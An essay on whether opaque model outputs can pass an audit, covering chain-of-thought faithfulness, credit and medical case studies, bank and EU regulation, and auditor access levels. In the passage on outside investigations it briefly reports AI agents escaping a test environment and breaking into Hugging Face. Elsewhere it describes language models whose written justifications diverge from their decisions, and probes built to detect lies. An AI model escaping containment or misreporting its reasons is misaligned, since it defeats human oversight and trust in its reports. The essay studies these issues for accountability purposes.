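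When tracing succeeds, it can find steps that a doctor would recognise. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a textbook case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. It had active features representing preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. In another case, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the trace did not clearly show which of the patient's symptoms had led the model to suspect a heart attack or something similar.

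### Comparison with a MYCIN trace

A chain of thought about this patient could look much like a MYCIN printout, with a series of medical claims leading to a recommendation. But the printout was a record of the rules MYCIN had tried. A language model generates its chain as text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the model's computation.

The model's explanation of 36 + 59 meets most of the conditions for reconstructable reasoning. Its steps are meaningful, they are enough to produce 95, and a pupil could check them one at a time. But the model did not use these steps to reach the answer. This hardly matters in arithmetic, where a correct calculation proves the result however the model got it, but it matters for a loan decision, because someone can often write a sensible argument for either approving or refusing the same application.

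Chains about such judgements are also less likely to explain the decision fully. A model might write that an applicant has heavy debts and a steady job, then refuse her without stating why the debts outweigh the job. MYCIN at least had a certainty factor for each rule and a fixed method of combining them, so a doctor could recalculate the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés and found that their justifications often diverged from their decisions. The researchers could detect this by comparing the two, but they note that even consistent reasons may not represent the model's internal computation.

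A doctor who rejected one of MYCIN's rules could work out which conclusions still followed from the others. If she rejects a step in a language model's chain of thought, she can delete it and run the model again. The model may then write a different argument for the same answer, or change its answer because the deletion disrupted the text, as happened in Why2Speak. The rerun shows her how the model reacts to the deletion, but not which conclusions follow from the steps she still accepts.

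An internal trace is better evidence of what happened than the model's own account, because researchers can test whether its steps affected the output. But its features have only the meanings researchers assign in their labels, and nobody can interpret its error nodes. Because so much of the influence passes through those nodes, a doctor could not derive the model's recommendation from the labelled steps herself.

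If a conventional program carries out a language model's written steps, those steps determine the answer. In Faithful CoT, a design Young describes, the model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. A lender could use it to turn an application into explicit conditions and calculations, each of which the applicant could dispute. The design works only for questions that can be expressed in code, and the model may mistranslate them. If it turned "I have just qualified as a nurse" into "six months in current job", the code would still run correctly, and the applicant would have to notice the omission herself.

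## What an audit tests and where opaque outputs fail

ISO 19011, the international guidelines for auditing management systems, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets a set of criteria. An auditor therefore needs evidence she can examine herself and criteria to compare it with, and a lender's assurance that its model is fair provides neither.

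### Decisions, models and organisations

An auditor can examine a single decision, a model or the organisation that runs the model, and each needs different evidence. To audit one loan refusal, she needs the applicant's file and a record of what the system did with it, and she might judge the refusal against the lender's written policy. To audit the model, she needs thousands of past decisions with their outcomes, and the developers' documents. To audit the organisation, she finds out who approved the model, who tested it and whether they followed the organisation's procedures.

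A model can pass an audit even if some of its decisions would fail one. Back-testing, for example, compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers did not use to build it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, notes that the purpose is to test the model, not individual forecasts. If a lender's model forecasts that 2% of borrowers will default and 2% do, the model passes, but the lender may still have refused someone because a clerk typed "6 months" in her job record instead of "60 months".

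An audit of the organisation is even less concerned with individual applicants. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank's internal auditors judge whether the bank manages its models rigorously and follows its own policies. They generally do not repeat the technical checks on a model. A bank whose policies allow opaque networks could therefore pass even if nobody there can explain why a network refused an applicant.

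### Six tests of one decision

ISO 19011 leaves the choice of criteria to each audit, so it does not list what an auditor must be able to do with a decision. Six tests cover most of what doctors, applicants and bank examiners have wanted from these systems:

1. Rerun the result and get the same output.
2. Trace each input to its source, such as a payslip or a laboratory report.
3. Compare the grounds for the decision with a criterion, such as a lending policy or a medical guideline.
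4. Locate a fault in the steps that led to the decision.
5. Correct the fault and predict what else the correction will change.
6. Let the affected person contest the decision, by disputing either the facts or the reasoning.

The table applies these tests to MYCIN's record of its rules, a credit scorecard, a 1990s neural network with a few hundred weights, and a language model that writes out its reasons.

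| Test | MYCIN's rule trace | Scorecard | 1990s network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the operator controls the version, settings and hardware |
| Trace inputs to their source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for the applicant's file, rarely for what the model learned in training |
| Compare the grounds with a criterion | Mostly, but not for the choice of drugs | Partly: the auditor can see the points but not why a factor counts | No, apart from checking the list of inputs | Only the written reasons, which may not be the real ones |
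| Locate a fault | Yes, in a rule | Yes, in a line | Only in the input data | In the input data, and sometimes inside the model after hours of tracing |
| Correct it with a predictable effect | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Let the person contest it | Yes, with a doctor's help | The facts, and the points if the lender discloses them | The facts only | The facts, and a written argument that may not have led to the decision |

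An auditor can rerun a small network and trace the inputs behind an opaque output, so the output passes those two tests. It fails when she needs to check whether the reasons for it meet a given criterion, find a fault inside the model, or predict the effect of a correction. The applicant can contest the facts the network was given, but has no way to contest how the network used them to reach its output.

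The tests that a network passes can uncover serious mistakes. An auditor who compares the file with a letter from the applicant's employer will find the clerk's mistaken "6 months" and can correct it and run the network again. The Federal Reserve and OCC called this process verification. They wanted banks to check that their data remained accurate and complete, that only approved people could change a model's code, and that a log recorded every change. A bank can run all these checks on a neural network as well as on a scorecard. Houston's teachers could not get even these checks on their scores.

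Comparing the grounds for a decision with the lender's policy is harder. Suppose the policy forbids counting maternity leave against an applicant. In a rule-based system, the auditor can search for rules about gaps in employment. On a scorecard, she can look up how many points an applicant loses for a gap. In a network, she can confirm that maternity leave is not an input, but the inputs may include income over the past two years, and several hidden units may respond to a drop in income in combination with age and occupation. She can remove the drop from one applicant's file and rerun the network. If the score rises, she knows that the drop mattered, but not whether the network treated it differently from a drop caused by unemployment.

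The difference between a scorecard and a network is clearest when someone corrects an error. Suppose an auditor finds that a scorecard gives tenants five points too few. If the lender adds the five points, every tenant's score rises by five and nobody else's changes. With a pass mark of 80, tenants who scored between 75 and 79 would get their loans, and the lender can count them before making the change. MYCIN's builders could also usually work out what a new rule would affect, although the order of the rules sometimes mattered.

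No single weight in a network accounts for the five points the tenants are missing. The lender could retrain the network with more examples of tenants who repaid, but training adjusts all the weights together and could change homeowners' scores too. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended comparing the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model with real outcomes before replacing the original. The lender can therefore measure the effect of a correction before launching the new network, but only after retraining.

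### Why rerunning can fail

Rerunning the result is the easiest test for a scorecard or a small network, but a large language model can fail it. These models are usually set to pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same question gets different answers. Operators can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, but even then the same prompt often produces different text.

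The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every result. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Computers that run language models keep more digits but add up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally two tokens are almost equally probable. The rounding then decides which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

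Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked the language model Qwen3-235B to tell them about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the server's other work, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

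Rounding differences can affect whether a model's answer is right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero, varying the number and type of processors and the number of questions it handled at once. Its accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. A small rounding difference is more likely to change the answer when the chain of thought is long. If an auditor reruns a borderline loan refusal and gets an approval, she may not be able to tell whether someone altered the system or a rounding difference changed the decision.

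The model may also have changed since the decision. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, warned in a June 2026 consultation report that outside suppliers may replace the model behind a service without adequate notice, and that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. The FSB did not measure how often this happens.

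To repeat a language model's decision exactly, an auditor needs much more than the applicant's file. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the records held by a company that uses another firm's model may include logs of its requests, the standing instructions it gave the model, any documents the model looked up, and a log of the model's actions. These records can establish what the model received and wrote. But they do not include the weights, so if the supplier withdraws that version, nobody outside the supplier can run it again.

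Outside investigators can face this problem even after a serious incident. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

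### American bank guidance before and after April 2026

For 15 years, the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 was the main American text on how banks should check their models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All those the Federal Reserve and OCC supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
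| Which systems | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, including methods based partly on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic, rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, or generative and agentic AI |
| Evidence that the design is sound | Documented support for all choices, including the theory | Review of the theory for some models, and interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
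| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and any changes to it |

Both texts call for "effective challenge", critical analysis by independent experts who can get the model changed. The 2011 guidance specified more of what those experts should be given. It called for documents detailed enough to explain the theory, data, key assumptions and mathematics, with support from published research and sound industry practice.

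SR 26-2 allows a bank to use other evidence, such as interpretability measures and benchmarking, where reviewing the theory is less practical. Interpretability measures, such as SHAP credits, estimate how a model uses its inputs. Benchmarking compares a model's outputs with those of another model. Neither can establish the grounds for a decision, as the two salary-checking networks illustrate. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks not to take too much comfort from a close match with a benchmark.

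But the old requirement did not ensure that a model's reasoning could be reconstructed either. A bank could document the theory of a neural network by explaining back-propagation, a theory of training that has nothing to do with borrowers. Scorecards had much the same gap. In 2026, the agencies may simply have recognised that many models have no theory of their subject to review. Measuring how such a model behaves is more useful than filing a description of its training method, provided the bank doesn't mistake the measurements for the model's reasons.

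SR 26-2 would probably exclude a program like MYCIN because such a program follows fixed rules without a statistical theory. It also excludes language models because generative AI is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers scorecards and older neural networks but leaves out both the easiest and the hardest of the four systems to audit. A bank must still decide for itself how to control the excluded systems, and Regulation B requires it to give applicants specific reasons whichever system it uses.

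SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but under a footnote, they can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. The OCC said that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

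### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further in making records compulsory. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. A high-risk system must automatically log events while it operates, and its supplier and the organisation using it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, but not for credit-scoring systems.

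A log with the time, the applicant's data, the model version and the score would help an auditor trace the inputs and perhaps rerun the result. But even if the log included every hidden value in the network, it might not show why the applicant was refused. If the log is kept for only six months, it may also be gone when a borrower applies for a mortgage a year after a refusal and discovers that the refusal rested on a mistake.

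The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could probably meet part of this duty by explaining that the score came first and an employee then approved the refusal. It is less clear how much the lender must disclose about the score itself. The right covers credit scoring and other listed uses, but not most AI in medical devices, so a patient often could not use it to question a diagnostic program.

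These duties are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is probably delayed too. An applicant in CK's position can still rely on the General Data Protection Regulation.

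### The Financial Stability Board's practices

In its consultation report, the FSB distinguishes transparency, or giving people appropriate information about a system, from explainability, or how well people can understand how the system turns inputs into outputs. Burrell had earlier made much the same distinction between secrecy and the opacity that remains even with full access.

The FSB would let banks accept less explainability where the stakes for customers are lower or the performance gain is large, as in some fraud detection. It suggests that credit decisions may need more. A bank that uses a hard-to-explain model should add what the FSB calls compensating controls, such as limits on what staff may use the model for, comparison with a rival model, stress tests, more validation and closer human supervision. If these do not reduce the risk enough, the bank should consider a more explainable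 system even if it performs worse.

Most of these controls reduce the harm from wrong decisions without explaining those decisions. Human supervision comes closest to providing an explanation, since an employee could reconsider a refusal and write down her own reasons. But those reasons would explain her decision, not the network's, and she may approve whatever the model recommends. The FSB itself lists excessive trust in automated systems as a risk.

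The FSB also advises banks to combine two or more explanation methods where appropriate. This can expose an unstable explanation, but the bank still has to choose between methods when they disagree, which is the problem Krishna and colleagues found. For AI agents, the FSB proposes tracing each reasoning step and action that led to an outcome. A log can reliably record which files an agent opened or which payments it made, but the agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence.

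GFMA, a trade association for financial firms, argued that the report should not become a general restriction on less explainable models. AEPROSER's *Response to Consultation*, from a Spanish association of outsourcing companies, proposed adding "reconstructability", meaning that a bank should be able to recover the chain of evidence linking the data, the model, the decision, any human checks and the person responsible. This would help an auditor a great deal, since a bank may otherwise be unable to establish even which version of a model refused someone. But it demands less than reconstructable reasoning, because a bank could document the whole chain around a neural network and still not know why the network gave the score it did.

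The FSB published its final report on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version contains 12 voluntary practices, and that the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers after the consultation. The explainability practice still favours explainable models where appropriate and extra controls elsewhere.

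### How much access an auditor needs

What an auditor can find also depends on how much of the system its owner lets her examine. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She chooses inputs and sees the outputs | She can rerun cases and search for bad outputs |
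| Grey-box | She also sees some internal values, such as the probability of each token | She can search more efficiently and find some problems that outputs hide |
| White-box | She has all the weights and hidden values and can train the model further | She can look for a fault inside the model and test possible corrections |
| Outside-the-box | She has the training data, source code, documents and results of internal tests | She can trace a problem to the data or to a developer's choice |

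Researchers define levels of access differently, so two auditors who both report "grey-box access" may have seen quite different evidence. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the term means having the logs and instructions of a working system but none of the model's internals.

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are a poor basis for an audit. Nobody can try every input, so an auditor who finds one failure cannot prove that there are no others. She also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows which cases she will test can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. When she does find a fault, the outputs give her little idea of how to fix it, beyond training on the cases that went wrong.

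In their best example, an auditor worries that a language model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. With black-box access, she can only compare its answers to different users, but white-box access lets her test whether a good classifier can tell from the model's hidden values if a user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could look for an applicant's sex in a credit network in the same way. Finding it would be less informative than not finding it, since the network might hold that information without using it.

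Companies have resisted giving this kind of access, partly to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues quote a claim Google made in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Google had a point, because the source code for a neural network contains almost nothing about how the network treats a particular applicant. But that argument does not apply to the weights, the training data or the company's internal test results.

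*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. With it, an auditor can query an AI system as often as she likes, use methods that do not depend on how the system works, and collect concrete evidence of how it behaves. This is compatible with Casper's position, since the two disagree mainly about when an auditor needs more access. The evidence is reliable only to the extent that the system she tests matches the one the public uses.

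*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers decide how much access outsiders get to the most advanced systems, and that they often allow only queries. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but outsiders often see behaviour that did not appear in the company's tests. Each group therefore lacks evidence that the other has.

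Goyal and colleagues tested how much difference access makes. They trained neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources: how far the probe could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The probes did three tasks:

- Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a lender approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points.
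- Detect whether a developer had secretly replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a different input.
- Detect whether a language model's reply was a lie.

The most useful resource depended on the task. To measure the gap between groups, more queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the model's internals, as expected, since the gap is a fact about outputs. To detect swapped responses, access to the internals mattered most, and the hidden layers nearest the input helped most, probably because they retain the most information about what the model received. To detect lies, the probe needed access to some hidden values, but deeper access added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that were missing from the probe's training examples.

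These results come from favourable conditions. The models in the first two tasks were small classifiers that the researchers had trained, and the probes learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Better methods might also reveal more with the same access. Still, the experiment suggests that a regulator could measure unequal treatment with many queries and little access, but would need to see inside the model to check that a company was reporting its outputs honestly.

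Deeper access improved detection without supplying reasons. The probe uses the hidden values to classify a reply as honest or a lie, but it is also a neural network. If the company disputes the result, the auditor can rerun the probe and report how often it was right on other replies. She cannot explain why it classified this reply as it did in terms the company could contest.

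## Whether testing outputs can replace inspecting reasons

The argument that opaque outputs fail an audit has three premises:

1. An audit must show that a decision rested on acceptable grounds.
2. Only a complete set of meaningful steps can show this.
3. A neural network's steps are not meaningful.

If all three premises are true, no neural network's output can pass an audit. But each premise has critics. Some researchers would judge a model by its results without asking for its reasons. Others think experiments on the inputs can reveal those reasons well enough, or point out that human experts cannot reliably report their own steps either. The premise about networks is true of most networks, but it matters less if a model with readable steps can do the same job.

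### Judging a model by its results

In 1990, after a study of neural networks, Anna Hart and Jeremy Wyatt asked how to evaluate "black boxes" as medical decision aids. Dybowski later argued that a neural network deserves the same acceptance as any other statistical model if it passes extensive tests, including tests on new patients, and someone keeps monitoring it.

Medicine already accepts some drugs without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol says that if forward-looking trials validate a model, doctors should be able to use it even if they have no idea why it works. The computer scientist Regina Barzilay adds that most clinicians don't understand the MRI scanners they rely on.

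Drugs are a better comparison for an opaque model than the scanner, since sometimes nobody knows how a drug works, whereas the scanner's engineers can explain how it turns signals into a picture and can trace a fault. But in a drug trial, researchers learn what happens when doctors use the drug, because they give it to some patients and not to others, at random, and compare how the two groups do. Most tests of a predictive model compare its predictions with the outcomes in old records. This measures how accurate the predictions are, but not what happens when doctors act on them.

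### The pneumonia records

A mid-1990s project to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home shows why the difference matters. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They built the models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the test patients had died.

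The records contained 46 facts about each patient. The neural network had 63 inputs because 17 of the facts, such as blood sodium level, went in as both a number and a category. It had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, and took about a day to train.

Another program learned if-then rules from the same records. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned a strange rule from one of the project's datasets, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

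Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

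A model that had learned this pattern could have recommended sending asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

### Why the test could not reveal the danger

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care. Suppose that 100 of them had asthma and five died despite intensive care. A model that gave each of them a 5% risk of death would be exactly right. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 would have died at home. A doctor deciding whether to send such patients home needs that 20% figure, but the records don't contain it. More records from hospitals that treat asthma the same way would only confirm the 5%.

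Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They explained that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would settle the question but would be unethical, since some very ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead giving the model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

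Such a trial would meet the standard for drugs, and it can succeed. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients. In that trial, giving clinicians the output of a model that predicted deaths reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

A trial mainly measures a model's average effect and can miss harm to a small group. Suppose 1,000 patients are treated with the model's help and 1,000 without it, and 30 in each group have asthma. If the model's advice raises deaths among the asthma patients from two to five, it adds three deaths to a group of 1,000 in which about 110 would die anyway. The totals for the two groups could easily differ by ten or more by chance alone.

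A more cautious first step is to run a model on current patients without showing doctors its output. Anna Goldenberg, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrests, describes this plan to Undark. It protects patients during the test, but it would not have exposed the asthma problem, because doctors would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care and the predictions of low risk would have remained accurate.

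### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring a model after launch can also give the wrong answer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

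The table adds invented figures to their example, with equal numbers of patients in the two groups. The last row gives the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours do |
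|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours has halved, but the model looks more accurate than before, so someone who monitored only its accuracy would consider the launch a success.

In the asthma case, monitoring would have given a warning only after more asthma patients had died at home than the model predicted. A drop in accuracy can also result from better care. If a hospital starts giving an effective treatment to patients whom a model has identified as high-risk, more of them survive and the model's predictions become less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simplified setting in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They conclude that even good performance on records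 from other hospitals does not guarantee that acting on a model will help patients.

Accuracy therefore cannot replace acceptable reasons. A trial of the model in use is much better evidence, and it might justify a hospital in adopting a model that nobody understands. But an auditor could not tell from the trial whether the model had a good reason to send one particular patient home.

Caruana points out that whether the grounds are acceptable also depends on the purpose. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside should use the asthma pattern, because asthma patients died less often under the care they received, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not use it. The model, its outputs and its accuracy on the records would be the same in both cases.

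### Why the team rejected the network

The team could probably have repaired the asthma problem in the network. Caruana and colleagues mention removing the asthma input or retraining the network without asthma patients. But they say the team rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive intensive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

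Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but it has one weight for asthma, so the team could find that weight and change it from negative to zero or positive. The team chose logistic regression even though it was less accurate.

The worry about other patterns was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the same 14,199 records and found two patterns that nobody on the original project had noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that the cause was again earlier and more intensive care.

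### What the earlier papers report

The project's own papers give limited support to the common account that the team gave up a much more accurate model for safety. In the 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many had died. Whether the models picked 10% of the patients or 60%, their error rates were all within 1% of one another. The researchers estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model would take about 450,000 patients on average.

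The retelling gives an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, but those figures come from a different dataset. On the 14,199 records, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead at only about 0.02, and their list of results for those records omits the network.

The larger gap matches the 2005 paper, in which the models predicted death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care for 686 test patients. These are some of its AUC scores:

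| Model | Trained on 800 patients | Trained on 1,601 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Simple Bayesian model | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| If-then rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression did much worse with twice as much data, which suggests a problem with how the researchers fitted it. Cooper and colleagues suspected the way they had chosen its inputs. The rules and the simple Bayesian model performed nearly as well as the network, and the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers could therefore have used a readable model without a clear loss of accuracy.

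None of the three papers from the project mentions the asthma rule or a decision to reject the network. The 2005 paper even favours the network, estimating that it could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. That estimate assumes that patients would do as well at home as in hospital. The network would have sent 394 of the test patients home, but 132 of them had been in hospital, so nobody knew how they would have done at home.

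Caruana co-wrote both the 1997 and 2005 papers, so his account of the rejection is first-hand, though he published it long afterwards. He and his colleagues infer that the network had learned the asthma pattern, but they do not report testing this. The pattern itself is better supported, because the later model found it in the same records.

### Changing one input at a time

The team did not need to understand any hidden units to check whether the network had learned the pattern. They could have changed asthma from "yes" to "no" in the record of each patient who had it and run the network again. If the predicted risk of death rose, the network was treating asthma as protective. Changing each of the 46 facts in turn for all 4,352 test patients would have taken about 200,000 runs, which was manageable even for a computer of the time.

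An experiment like this can expose a bad ground for a decision from the outputs alone, so the premise that only meaningful steps can reveal such grounds is too strong.

The experiment has to be designed carefully, however, because one of the network's inputs was the number of diseases a patient had, and asthma was one of the ten diseases counted. Changing asthma to "no" without lowering the count would describe a patient who could not exist. The effect of asthma may also depend on other facts, and checking combinations is a much larger job because the 46 facts form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Someone who knows about asthma also has to read the output and recognise that a lower predicted risk for asthma patients is a bad result.

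Whether such experiments are enough depends on the criterion. If a lender's policy forbids using an applicant's sex, an auditor can change that entry in every file and see whether any decision changes. This shows whether the entry itself had an effect, but it will not find a stand-in for sex. Sometimes, as with the drop in income after maternity leave, the test can show only that a fact mattered, not whether the network treated it as the policy requires.

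### Experts who misreport their reasons

Demanding meaningful and complete steps may also be unfair, because human experts often cannot supply them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by in a shop were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost everyone denied that the position had affected them. The specialists behind MYCIN's rules had similar trouble saying why the rules were correct.

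John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh later replied that some situations justify a stricter standard for algorithms. The physician Isaac Kohane, whose position is closer to Zerilli's, says in Undark that much of medicine is already a black box, resting on publications that few doctors read in detail, and that people should worry more about how often the new models are wrong.

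Nisbett and Wilson's results are a good reason to distrust an expert's account of her own thinking. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because of his accent but sincerely writes that his debts are too high, her note does not record how she reached the decision. Her decision fails the definition of reconstructable reasoning, just as the network's does. Some human decisions should therefore fail an audit too, but that is no reason to pass the network's. Lenders adopted scorecards partly because credit managers had been judging people by impression.

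A loan officer's note of her reasons can be useful to an auditor even if it misreports what led to her decision. If the note says that debts above half of income are too high, the auditor can compare this with the lender's policy and look for applicants she approved with the same level of debt. The applicant can show that his debts are lower than she thought. Another officer can decide the case again on the stated ground alone, and if that ground justifies a refusal, the refusal can stand whatever first prompted it. A network's score includes no reason that the auditor could check, the applicant could dispute or another officer could reassess.

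In one respect, the network is easier to examine than the officer. An auditor can send it the same application a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas an officer might remember the earlier versions or guess what the auditor is testing. But a fault in a lender's only model affects everyone who applies, while an officer's hidden preference affects only the applicants she sees, and a colleague may not share it.

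### Readable models in place of networks

A hospital or lender can avoid much of this argument by using a model whose steps people can read. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that complex models and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in accuracy.

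Her main example is a rival to COMPAS, the program whose scores Eric Loomis could not check. The rival predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- He is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

Rudin reports that these three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. With that many facts, if clerks enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record.

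The three rules are easy to read, but that does not make them acceptable. The first treats a man differently from a woman of the same age and record. A defendant can see this and object, and a court can decide whether to allow it.

Rudin also argues that readable models can become more accurate because they help people find mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team improved its predictions much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

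### Additive models with curves

The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records is an additive model, like a scorecard, but more flexible:

log odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a starting value that reflects the overall death rate, and x₁, x₂, … are the facts about the patient. Each f is a straight line in logistic regression but can be any curve in this model, so the risk can stay level until a patient is 50 and then rise. A term such as f₁₂ depends on two facts together, and people can read it as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model had one term for each of the 46 facts and ten for pairs of facts.

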